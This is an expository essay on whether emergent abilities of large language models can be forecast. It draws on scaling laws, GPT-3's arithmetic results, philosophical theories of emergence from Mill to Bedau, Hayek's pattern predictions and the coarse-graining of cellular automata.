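# Anticipating and Predicting Emergent Capabilities in Large Trained Models

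## Emergent abilities, scaling trends and two kinds of forecast

In artificial intelligence, emergent abilities are skills that large language models have and smaller models of the same design lack. The term took on this meaning around 2021 and 2022. Researchers had noticed that the general quality of models improved with size so regularly that a formula could forecast it, but scores on some skills, such as arithmetic, stayed near zero as models grew and then rose at a certain size. Whether anyone could have predicted such a skill depends a good deal on what the forecast is meant to cover, and also on how developers build and test the models.

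### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its parameters, the many adjustable numbers in the function, start out random. During training, a program feeds in text from the web and from books, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable, repeating this billions of times. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, programmers specify only how the model learns and discover afterwards what it can do.

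Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. A common rule of thumb estimates compute as six operations per parameter per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. For the largest model, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

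Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, to measure whether a model can do tasks such as translating a letter or adding up a bill. A low loss alone does not show this. The result on a benchmark is called a downstream score. To test a model that only continues text, Brown and colleagues used few-shot prompting, in which the tester writes out some solved examples (typically 10 to 100), adds one unsolved case, and lets the model continue. The parameters do not change, so the model can only use the examples through what it already learned in training.

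### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of models of different scale. The simplest kind is a power law. With L for loss and C for training compute, it reads

L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that the analyst estimates from data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains one model with 10²⁰ operations and gets a loss of 3.00, then a second with ten times the compute and gets 2.67. The ratio between the two is 0.89, which makes b about 0.05. If the law holds, every further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89 again, so the developer can expect 2.38 at 10²² operations and 2.12 at 10²³. That is a forecast for a model a hundred times as costly as anything the developer has trained so far.

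A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the loss of real models has stayed close to such a line. Brown and colleagues extended an earlier trend in loss by two more orders of magnitude of compute and saw only slight departures. The loss cannot keep following the line down forever, because text is never wholly predictable. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) mention this limit in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* and contrast the regularity of the loss with the irregularity of particular abilities.

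### Wei and colleagues' definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of emergent abilities and gave the definition that most later work repeats. An ability is emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones do not, and it "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". On a graph of score against scale, the score stays close to the level of random guessing until some threshold, then climbs well above that level.

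Random guessing gives an average score of 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options. One of Wei and colleagues' examples of emergence is MMLU, an exam of this kind covering 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it only starts to help at scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only at about 10²³ operations or more.

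Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and conclude that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. This follows if the small models all score at chance, because extending a flat line of scores only gives more of the same flat line. But the first half of the definition also covers abilities that develop gradually. CSET gives the example of a professional basketball player, who has abilities he lacked at the age of five but built them up in small steps, so an observer could have followed the trend. The first half therefore leaves out suddenness, which talk of thresholds takes for granted. (Other researchers argue that the suddenness often comes from the scoring rule.) The second half rules out only one method of forecasting, which is extending a curve of scores.

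### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

The standard example is adding two numbers below 1,000. Brown and colleagues tested each of the eight sizes of GPT-3 on 2,000 of these sums, with 50 worked examples in the prompt and no credit for an answer with any wrong digit. The table shows the results beside the same models' results on TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions.

| Parameters | Three-digit sums right | Out of 2,000 | TriviaQA questions right |
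|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 3 | 7.0% |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 9 | 16.3% |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 6 | 26.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 11 | 32.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 15 | 42.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 18 | 51.6% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 168 | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 1,608 | 71.2% |

Accuracy on addition rises from about 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Memorised answers do not seem to explain the improvement. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 test problems and found only 17, and many of the model's errors were ones a person might make, such as forgetting to carry a 1.

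A forecaster who had seen no model above 6.7 billion parameters could have drawn a straight line through the scores of the smallest model and the 6.7-billion-parameter model, with size on a logarithmic axis. This crude method would have predicted that the largest model would score 1.5% on addition and 88% on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA forecast is poor, at 17 points too high, but the addition forecast is much worse, at 79 points too low.

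A forecaster who also saw the 13-billion-parameter model's results could have said with some confidence that the skill had begun to form and that a bigger model would be better at it. An 8% score is too low to be useful, but 168 exact answers are too many to be luck. The forecaster could not have said how much better the bigger model would be, because the 1% and 8% scores fit almost any curve. A straight line through them, again with size on a logarithmic axis, gives 38% at 175 billion parameters. An S-shaped (logistic) curve, which levels off as it nears 100%, gives more than 99%. A straight line with size on a linear axis gives about 200%, which is impossible. The true score was between the first two estimates, and the data gave no reason to prefer either.

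Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the scale at which three-digit arithmetic emerges in GPT-3, though the model of that size got only 8% of the sums right. The score rose tenfold in the next model up, which has 175 billion parameters. Because the series has no model between those sizes, we can't tell whether the score rose suddenly or steadily with scale.

These numbers are now out of date. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition for four open models, three of which have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues had warned that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, and that better data can lower it. Newer small models also train on far more text than GPT-3 did, so their parameter counts understate the compute used to train them.

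### Other senses of "emergent"

According to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, academic writers most often use the definition of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues. But "emergent" has several other meanings in the same literature, and authors do not always say which they mean.

- Some mean that the ability is sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the 2022 definition with the word "suddenly" added to it, along with a note that the suddenness is contested.
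- Some mean that nobody trained for it: the model picked the ability up as a by-product of learning to predict tokens. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find this usage in work on legal reasoning and on reasoning by analogy.
- Some mean only that the ability surprised people.
- In the study of complex systems, the word applies to behaviour of a whole that is hard to work out from its parts, as with ant colonies or market prices. CSET remarks that everything a neural network can do is emergent in this sense, since no one can read an ability off billions of separate parameters.
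- Krakauer and colleagues themselves want something stricter. For them a system shows emergence when it reorganises so that a shorter description, with far fewer variables, is enough to predict its behaviour. Pressure and total mass do this for a fluid, where the alternative is to track each molecule.

In practice, a capability can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. GPT-3's general knowledge and arithmetic were both by-products of next-token training, but its general knowledge grew gradually. A jump that has been forecast is still sudden, though it should not surprise anyone who read the forecast. Krakauer and colleagues do not require abruptness. They look for a compact internal representation of the task, so they would not accept a curve of benchmark scores as sufficient evidence. GPT-3's 80% score is compatible with either a compact procedure for carrying digits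 or a large collection of special cases.

### Anticipating and predicting

Parents expect a baby to walk at around the age of one because that is when other babies walk. They can expect this without observing their own child. But if they predict that she will take her first steps this week, it is because they have seen her pull herself up on chairs and shuffle along the edge of the sofa.

The two kinds of forecast are anticipating and predicting. Anticipating means expecting an outcome, or a kind of outcome, from how other systems of the same kind have behaved, without examining the particular system. Predicting means using information about a particular system to say what it will do, and when or how well. Ball and co-authors, who study emergence in complex systems, give a formal version of the distinction, based on how much can be learned about a system's distant future from its past.

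With language models, anticipation draws on the record of other models. Anyone who had watched GPT-3 acquire arithmetic could have anticipated that LaMDA, a Google model, would acquire it too, and this would have been correct. The threshold would not have carried over so well. On a mixed test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, Wei and colleagues place GPT-3's rise at about 2 × 10²² operations and LaMDA's at 10²³, five times as much. (Part of the difference may simply reflect which sizes each company happened to train.)

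Extending a scaling law is closer to prediction, if the term is used a little loosely. The small models are not the planned large one, but they share its design and data, so the forecaster extrapolates from that recipe's own curve rather than from someone else's model. The second half of Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities rules out extrapolating downstream scores in this way. It does not rule out anticipation, since one could accept every emergent ability they list and, because of those cases, expect the next generation of models to bring more.

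### What a forecast may state

People who claim to have foreseen an ability can mean quite different things by it. A forecast may state at least four things.

The least demanding forecast is that some new ability will emerge. By 2022 this was a fairly safe forecast. Wei and colleagues found dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, on which even the largest GPT-3 and Google PaLM models scored no better than chance. They called these tasks prime candidates for future emergence.

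Predicting which ability will emerge is harder, and it requires someone to have thought of the ability and have a test for it. Scores on that test that stay flat as models grow can also be misleading. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, given one worked example, scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different architecture at a similar size. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a redesign.

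Forecasters also need to predict the scale at which the ability will appear. Someone who correctly argued in 2020 that GPT-3's design could handle Word in Context would still have needed to know how much larger the model had to be. PaLM succeeded with about eight times GPT-3's training compute, while a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with roughly as much compute as GPT-3, scored much lower.

The last thing to forecast is how good the model will be. A forecaster who saw GPT-3 reach 8% on addition could have correctly named the ability and predicted that it was coming. But estimates for the next model still ranged from 38% to nearly 100%, too wide to tell whether it would get most sums wrong or nearly all of them right.

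## Does calling a property emergent mean it cannot be predicted?

Wei and colleagues included unpredictability in their definition of an emergent ability. By then, philosophers studying chemical compounds, living things and conscious minds had disagreed for well over a century about whether emergence requires unpredictability. Much of their disagreement is about what "predict" means. It can mean deducing a property from the parts, expecting it because it appeared last time, or having a computer work through every step. A property can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another.

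### Resultants and emergents

In 1843, John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes combine. When two forces push on a body together, the effect equals that of one push followed by the other, so anyone who knows the two forces can add them to find their joint effect. Chemical reactions do not work this way. Sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid react to produce salt and water, which is in no sense the sum of what a base and an acid do alone. Mill called laws of the additive kind homopathic and laws of the chemical kind heteropathic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, heteropathic laws correspond to what later British philosophers called emergent laws.

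The word came from George Henry Lewes, who in 1875 contrasted emergents with "resultants". The biologist C. Lloyd Morgan later described resultants as "additive and subtractive only, and predictable", and emergents as new and unpredictable. The mention of adding and subtracting is misleading because, as the philosopher Jaegwon Kim points out in *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), a property does not become less predictable when the calculation is hard. If a property of the whole can be derived from its parts, it is a resultant, however long the derivation.

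C. D. Broad gave the most careful version of the view that emergent properties cannot be predicted in 1925. He called a whole's characteristic properties emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts on their own and in other arrangements. In the case of silver chloride, he accepted that silver and chlorine fix the compound's properties completely, since the same two elements in the same proportions and relations always give the same compound. But he denied that someone who knew everything about silver and everything about chlorine, and had never come across the compound, could work out its properties.

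Broad held that scientists cannot predict an emergent property before they have observed its first instance, but can predict it afterwards. A chemist who has observed silver chloride once can write down a law that links its composition to its properties. Broad called this a trans-ordinal law, because it connects one level of organisation with the next, and he said that scientists can use it to make predictions like any other law. *Explaining Emergence* (Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt, 1997) similarly says that emergent phenomena are unpredictable until somebody describes them, and that afterwards, in a sense, they no longer are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broad thought a property is emergent because its law is fundamental, and that its initial unpredictability is a consequence of emergence rather than part of the definition.

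The chemical example began to fail in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics let chemists calculate key properties of bonds that nobody had yet observed (Lohse, 2025, *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*). The calculations are approximate and do not cover every property or every compound, and philosophers of chemistry still argue about how much they settled. But the idea that every compound needs its own brute law, which had seemed a plain fact about nature in 1925, now looked more like a result of how little chemists knew at the time.

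### Unpredictable from what information?

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that calling a property emergent is incomplete, like calling a town "distant" without saying from where. The full statement has to name a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and the facts about the parts that the predictor may use. A property is emergent relative to these three if it does not follow from the theory and the listed facts. Silver chloride's properties were emergent relative to the chemistry that Broad knew, but many of them are not emergent relative to quantum mechanics.

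Whether a property counts as emergent depends on which facts may be used to predict it. Suppose the permitted facts about chlorine include that it forms a white solid with silver. A chemist can then deduce the solid immediately, and if facts of this kind are always permitted, no property is emergent. If the chemist may use only the weights of the atoms, almost every property is emergent. Disputes about whether a property "could have been predicted" are often disputes about which facts are permitted.

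Kim thinks the part of the idea of emergence that philosophers like Hempel salvaged was largely trivial. Emmeche and colleagues raise a related worry: science had no tolerable theory of electricity before Maxwell, but it would be odd to say that electricity was emergent until he published. They accept the awkward consequence that we can never be sure whether a gap in our explanations is permanent. In the 1830s the physiologist Johannes Müller thought nobody would ever measure the speed of a nervous impulse. Within two decades Hermann von Helmholtz had measured it at about 30 metres per second.

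The relative notion of emergence is thin as an account of what the world contains, but it is the right one for forecasting, because a forecaster always works with a particular method and particular data. The second half of Wei and colleagues' definition is relative in this sense. The method is to extend a curve, and the only data allowed are the scores of smaller models on the same test. Three-digit addition in GPT-3, for instance, was emergent relative to the scores of the six smallest models. We cannot conclude from this whether another method or measurement would have revealed the ability earlier.

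### Kim on induction and theory

Kim wanted a notion of emergence that depended less on the state of our knowledge. He distinguished two kinds of predictability. Let M be the complete physical structure of a system (its parts, their properties and their arrangement), and let E be some property of the whole.

E is inductively predictable if people have seen it accompany M before, so that they expect E when they learn that another system has M. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, gives the example of pain and the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever the brain does when we are in pain. If we know that Jones's C-fibres will fire at a certain time, and that everyone whose C-fibres fire feels pain, we can predict that Jones will feel pain at that time. We make good predictions like this every day. This one draws on both kinds of forecast distinguished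 earlier, since it needs a fact about Jones and a regularity observed in other people.

E is theoretically predictable if someone who knew everything about M, including the laws that govern its parts, could work out from that knowledge alone that E would appear. The prediction about Jones fails this test because pain already appears in its second premise. People got that premise by asking those whose C-fibres were firing how they felt, not from neurophysiology. On Kim's reading, the emergentists accepted that emergent properties are inductively predictable and denied only that they are theoretically predictable.

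Two barriers can prevent a theoretical prediction. One is that we may lack the concept of E. A theory of neurons has terms for voltages and chemicals, and somebody who had never felt anything could learn the whole theory without acquiring the concept of pain. Samuel Alexander, another of the British emergentists, imagined a being with unlimited powers of calculation that knew the basic principles of physics and the state of the universe before life began. He thought it could predict where all matter would later be, but not the qualities that living and minded things would have.

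The other barrier remains even when we know E well. A new system may have a structure M* that resembles M in important respects but is not the same. If the link between M and E is a brute correlation, it applies only to systems with M, so we cannot use it to predict whether the new system will have E, a different property E*, or neither. For example, being familiar with pain in humans does not tell us what, if anything, a creature with a rather different nervous system would feel.

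Kim also describes three steps for getting past these barriers. The first is to define E by what it does. To be a gene, for example, is to be whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring. The second is to find the thing in the system that does this job, which turned out to be DNA. The third is to find a theory that explains how it does the job. Someone who knows only the chemistry can then say whether a given system has genes, because having genes just means having some molecule that does this job. A correlation between M and E cannot replace these steps, because it is an extra fact about E that the predictor has brought in from outside.

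On Kim's account, a property is emergent if nobody can define it by its causal role. He thinks the early emergentists were mostly wrong about chemistry and biology, and that the felt qualities of conscious experience are the best remaining candidates. He does not count perception, inference and reasoning as emergent. Kim notes that we can imagine designing a new device to do these things, and arguably have built some. We would not know how to design a device that has conscious experience, except by copying a system that already had it.

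The weak point is the inference that a property definable by its role is also predictable. Kim says that knowledge of the lower level lets us identify, in principle, whatever fills the role. But a structure can have billions of parts that each obey a simple rule, and perhaps nobody can tell what the whole does without following the parts one step at a time.

### Bedau and derivation by simulation

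Mark Bedau made this situation the basis of a definition in 1997. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent, in his sense, if someone could derive it from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system. (Ball and co-authors use "weak" and "strong" differently, according to whether other realisations of a system let one anticipate the outcome.)

Cellular automata provide the clearest examples. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time, each following a fixed rule about its neighbours. In the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, every cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three are alive.

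In Conway's Game of Life, each cell in a two-by-two square of live cells has three live neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell touches more than two of them, so no new cells come alive. We therefore know, without running any steps, that the square will look the same after a million. The R-pentomino, five live cells in a shape a little like the letter r, takes 1,103 steps to settle into 116 live cells, some of them in small patterns that keep travelling across the grid forever. Nobody knows how to get from the five cells to the 116 except by applying the rule 1,103 times.

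If there is no shortcut to the final state of the R-pentomino, that state is weakly emergent, while the state of the square is not, although both follow the same rule. The label therefore applies to a particular outcome, not to the whole automaton. Some automata even allow coarse forecasts about blocks of cells when there is no shortcut for single cells. The rule and the five starting cells fully determine what happens to the R-pentomino, but Bedau argues that even a calculator like Alexander's would have to go through the steps to find out.

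Bedau remarked that some people would not count going through the steps as predicting. Lohse disagrees with them, using Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as an example. The model puts two types of household on a grid, and a household moves if too many of its neighbours, say more than 70%, are of the other type. The grid separates into uniform districts, although no household insists on living among its own kind. No formula gives the final map, but a computer can produce it in moments by going through the steps. If a real neighbourhood worked like the model in every relevant respect, we could forecast its districts long before they formed, and we would also understand how they came about. Lohse observes that if this did not count as prediction, much of what scientists ordinarily call predicting would not count either.

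He seems right about the word "emergent". But his argument depends on the computer simulating the neighbourhood faster than the neighbourhood itself changes, because otherwise we would learn nothing in advance.

### In practice and in principle

Bedau's weak emergence falls between two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a property is unpredictable in practice, meaning that better data, methods or computers could in principle overcome the difficulty. The second is that it is unpredictable in principle, meaning that no amount of knowledge about the parts would help, because of how the world is. Philosophers usually call these weak and strong emergence, using "weak" more broadly than Bedau does.

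Prediction very often fails in practice, even where the basic laws are known. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) reviews the states of matter that physicists have found and notes that theorists failed to predict most of them, including superconductivity. They did predict a few, such as topological insulators, which conduct electricity on the surface but not inside. In each of these cases they used simplified models that kept only a few features, rather than starting from the full equations for a specific material. McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and the parts lack, and says nobody has shown that unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

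Past surprises are far from enough to show that a property is unpredictable in principle. Lohse examines three arguments from social science for this kind of unpredictability and finds that none succeeds.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that an organisation's response to an event such as a tax reform depends on an internal structure built up by its past decisions, and that outsiders cannot know this structure. Lohse replies that they can learn about it by interviewing staff and reading guidelines, though this may be tedious. A defender of Luhmann could object that nobody can inspect the members' minds, but social scientists base their forecasts on stable patterns in how organisations of a certain type behave. These patterns support rough predictions, though Lohse admits that a critic might find that standard too lenient. Friedrich Hayek made a similar allowance when he distinguished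 predicting a pattern from predicting its details.

Another argument is based on chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one ten-billionth makes the forecast useless after about 33 steps, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more. Lohse accepts that this would be an insurmountable barrier for humans, even though the system is fully deterministic, but objects that nobody has shown that social systems are chaotic in this sense. One advocate of the argument cites the press conference of November 1989 at which a spokesman's improvised answer led to the opening of the Berlin Wall. But showing that a system is chaotic requires equations that fit it, and finding those requires knowing the system's boundaries, which variables describe it and how they changed over a long period. The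 evidence for chaos is disputed even for stock markets.

Lohse's last case applies Broad's theory to society, where there may be laws linking individuals to institutions that nobody could deduce from knowledge of individuals. But the failure to deduce such laws is poor evidence that nobody could. Broad's case was persuasive in the 1920s because chemists knew a great deal about atoms and still could not derive the properties of compounds. Social scientists know far less about individuals than those chemists knew about atoms, so they may be failing only because they have more to learn.

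### A larger model as a new structure

To apply these accounts to a language model, we have to decide what counts as its structure M. One candidate is the trained model with its final parameter values. Anyone who has these values can calculate the model's answer to any sum. An ability that a benchmark measures is also easy to define by its role, because a benchmark is a set of inputs with a rule for which outputs are correct. For example, being able to add three-digit numbers means having some mechanism that leads from the question to the correct digits. So by Kim's test, none of the benchmark abilities that Wei and colleagues call emergent is emergent.

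That does not help a forecaster, who must predict before the training run, when there are no final parameters. The forecaster has only the recipe, which consists of the design, the data, the number of parameters and the amount of compute. If a developer uses the same recipe twice, then by simple induction the second model should have much the same abilities as the first. The random seed may differ, but Kim allows for this too, since a structure can give a property a stable chance of appearing, as long as that chance is itself lawlike.

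A larger model, however, is an M*. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters resembled the 13-billion version in design and data, but no one had seen a model of that structure before. The smaller model's score on three-digit sums is strictly a fact about the smaller model. To predict the larger model's score, a forecaster must also assume that the trend across the smaller sizes continues. This assumption does not follow from the scores, and nobody has derived it from the workings of a neural network. As with any inductive assumption, we can trust it only as far as it has held in the past.

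The success of forecasts from smaller models to larger ones has depended on the quantity being forecast. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend set by smaller models, but almost any curve would have fit the early addition scores, so they had no steady trend to extend.

Language models are nevertheless easier to predict than the case Kim had in mind. A human brain and the nervous system of a very different creature are not points on a common scale, so a forecaster has no trend to extend from one to the other. Models in a series differ mainly in a few quantities, and a forecaster can vary these, observe the effects and check the trend on sizes that already exist. This advantage shrinks when a developer changes the design or the training method as well as the size.

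Kim's barrier of the missing concept also has a milder, practical counterpart in large models. Nobody could have forecast the scale at which chain-of-thought prompting begins to help before somebody thought of prompting that way. But once people had the idea, they could describe it in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and test old models for it.

### Havlík's argument from training

Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, is more pessimistic. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he starts from the fact that we completely understand the simple arithmetic each artificial neuron performs. He argues that we still cannot analytically derive the abilities of a large language model (LLM) from the behaviour of its neurons or from its training data. He compares this with cellular automata, which Bedau claims we can only simulate. For neural networks, Havlík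 prefers the word "realisation" to "simulation" because, he argues, the only way to find out which abilities training will produce is to carry it out. He offers the parallel with Bedau as a hypothesis, but he also calls it very difficult and "probably impossible" to predict a model's abilities beforehand.

An exact simulation of a training run would perform the same operations on the same numbers, so it would be a training run and would produce the model. Lohse's solution for Schelling's districts therefore doesn't work here. A computer can simulate decades of house moves in moments, but an exact copy of a training run is no quicker than the original unless it runs on faster hardware. Anyone who insists on deriving the exact result will usually learn it no sooner than the developer does.

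The rest does not follow from Bedau's definition. An outcome is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it, so Havlík would have to show that no shortcut exists. He instead offers evidence that training is complicated. He points out that neural networks are nonlinear, but so is the Game of Life, which contains a square whose future anyone can work out. He also cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) in which changing one starting weight by about a ten-billionth could have the same effect as drawing all the weights again. This is good evidence that nobody will predict the final weights, but an ability is not a set of weights, since two models could differ in every parameter and both add correctly. Researchers can test whether they usually do by repeating the training run.

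Loss is the clearest counterexample to the general claim. It is a property of the whole model that can't be determined from individual neurons, and it results from the same complicated training, yet researchers forecast it. Havlík himself describes the regular trends in loss and quotes some researchers' comparison with the gas laws, which relate pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. So the complexity of the parts cannot, by itself, rule out forecasts about the whole. If abilities are harder to forecast than loss, there must be a more specific reason.

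Havlík also infers too quickly that what cannot be derived cannot be predicted. Bedau's definition is about derivations from the underlying rules. A forecaster who trains ten small models and extends the trend to a large one does not derive the large model's behavior from those rules. The small models are separate systems, not simulations of the large one, so the evidence they give is inductive. Such a forecast can be wrong, but neither Bedau's definition nor Broad's excludes it.

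Havlík calls an ability emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and arises from the interaction of neurons that lack it. The ability does not have to be unpredictable. He objects that Wei and colleagues' definition gives the false impression that only abilities which improve suddenly are emergent. If developers had only ever built very large models, he argues, the abilities and their causes would be the same, but there would be no small models for comparison. Under his definition, GPT-3's general knowledge and its arithmetic are both emergent, although the general knowledge was much easier to forecast.

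## Predicting a pattern without predicting the instance

People can often forecast what kind of thing a complex system will do without knowing the particulars. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1950s and 1960s that in some sciences nobody may ever do better than this. Forty years later, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld used cellular automata to show how a system can be predictable in outline even if its details have to be simulated step by step.

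### Hayek's pattern predictions

Hayek set out the idea in *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) and developed it in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964). He thought that to predict a particular event, a scientist needs both a theory of which circumstances the event depends on and the values of those circumstances. In economics or evolutionary biology, there may be far too many values to collect. The scientist can then predict only what follows from the theory without the missing values, which Hayek called a pattern prediction.

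Hayek's main economic example was the system of equations that Léon Walras used to relate the prices and quantities of everything bought and sold. Anyone who knew the value of every parameter in the equations could calculate every price. Hayek agreed with Vilfredo Pareto that it would be absurd to suppose anyone could know all these values, and that the equations were never meant for calculating prices.

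An equation with unknown constants still excludes some outcomes, so observations can refute it. For example, without values for its constants a and b, the power law for loss can't predict any particular model's loss, but it still requires loss to fall by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. In the earlier invented example, the first two losses were 3.00 and 2.67, so the third must be 2.38. Measurement error aside, a third loss of 2.55 would refute the law, because no values of a and b fit all three numbers. The first two losses alone could not have refuted it, since any two losses fit some choice of a and b. But they do determine a and b, so the forecaster can then predict particular losses as well as the pattern.

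*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a later paper on Hayek's method, rates how much a prediction tells us on a scale from 0 to 1. A statement that excludes nothing has degree 0, and a statement that excludes all but one possible event has degree 1. A pattern prediction falls in between, and its degree rises as the scientist fills in more values. Hayek wrote mostly about missing values, which the paper calls the data problem. The paper also describes a theory problem, in which the scientist does not know which variables belong in the equation or how they are connected. In that case, even perfect data would not produce a precise prediction.

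A forecast can be very useful even if it rules out only a little. In a passage from the 1955 essay, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 2174* (2017), Hayek argued that "the moon will not be full tomorrow" is as much a prediction as the exact minute of the next full moon. The two differ only in how much they exclude. A traveller who learns that there is no water along a route has learned something more important than most positive facts about it.

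This answer shows that a weak forecast can be useful, but not that any particular one is. The traveller benefits because he might otherwise have set out without water. A forecast that the next language model will gain some new ability rules out only the case in which it gains none, and few developers would have planned for that case anyway.

A forecast of a pattern can also be exact. Hayek thought scientists of complex systems should relax Karl Popper's demand for theories that a few measurements could refute. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1964 essay, questions whether they need to. Nobody can forecast the state of a chaotic system far in the future, but researchers can calculate where the system passes from orderly to chaotic behaviour and check this by measurement. Predicting the transition instead of the state gives them an exact test. This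 approach works only if the new quantity behaves regularly enough to predict, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found a way to check that.

### Computational irreducibility

The computer scientist and physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps drastically faster than running it through all those steps. A planet on a fixed circular orbit is reducible, because anyone who knows its period can work out its position a million years from now without following each lap. Wolfram suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why scientists struggle to model complex ones. The idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence.

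Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that physicists seldom want to predict every detail of a system, so simulation may not be the only way to learn about computationally irreducible systems.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested the point on Wolfram's elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour three cells, and a rule assigns black or white to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under rule 128, for example, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so black stretches shrink from both ends.

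### How to coarse-grain an automaton

To coarse-grain a system is to describe it with less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld's procedure has four steps.

1. Group the cells into blocks of N.
2. Work out how the blocks change. For every possible content of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for N steps and record what the middle block becomes. Influence travels one cell per step, so nothing outside the three blocks can reach the middle one in that time. This step loses no information.
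3. Choose a projection, which replaces each block with a single cell that has fewer possible states. For instance, a block might count as black if all its cells are black and as white otherwise. The detail disappears here.
4. Check that the coarse cells follow a rule of their own. If two sets of three blocks look the same after projection, their middle blocks must still look the same after projection once the N steps have run. If any pair of cases fails, go back and try another projection or block size.

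In symbols, with a for the starting row, f for the original rule, P for the projection and g for the coarse rule, the condition is

P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a))

where f^N means N steps of the original rule. Running the system and then discarding detail has to give the same result as discarding the detail first and then running the coarse rule.

For Rule 128 with blocks of two cells, the check passes if a pair counts as black only when both cells are black, and fails if a pair counts as black when at least one cell is. Write 1 for black and 0 for white. Under the second definition, the rows 11 11 11 and 01 11 10 both count as three black pairs. Two steps later the middle pair is 11 in the first row and 00 in the second, so the coarse colours alone don't determine the next coarse colour.

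Rule 146 produces a texture that looks random. A cell becomes black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if it is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if it was solid, meaning all three cells were black. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row. Over three steps, which make up one coarse step, a block therefore ends up solid only if all nine cells in it and its two neighbouring blocks were black, so the blocks follow rule 128. A forecaster who cares only about solid blocks can predict them without running rule 128, because a block is solid after k coarse steps only if it started at the centre of 2k + 1 solid blocks.

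Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether those rules cannot be coarse-grained or whether the search just needed a more powerful computer.

### What coarse-graining loses

The coarse description of rule 146 leaves out nearly everything that makes the rule look complicated. In a random row with equal numbers of black and white cells, about one block in eight starts out solid, and only one in 512 is solid a single coarse step later. After that, the forecast is that there will be few or no solid blocks. This is correct, but it gives no information about the random-looking activity that continues.

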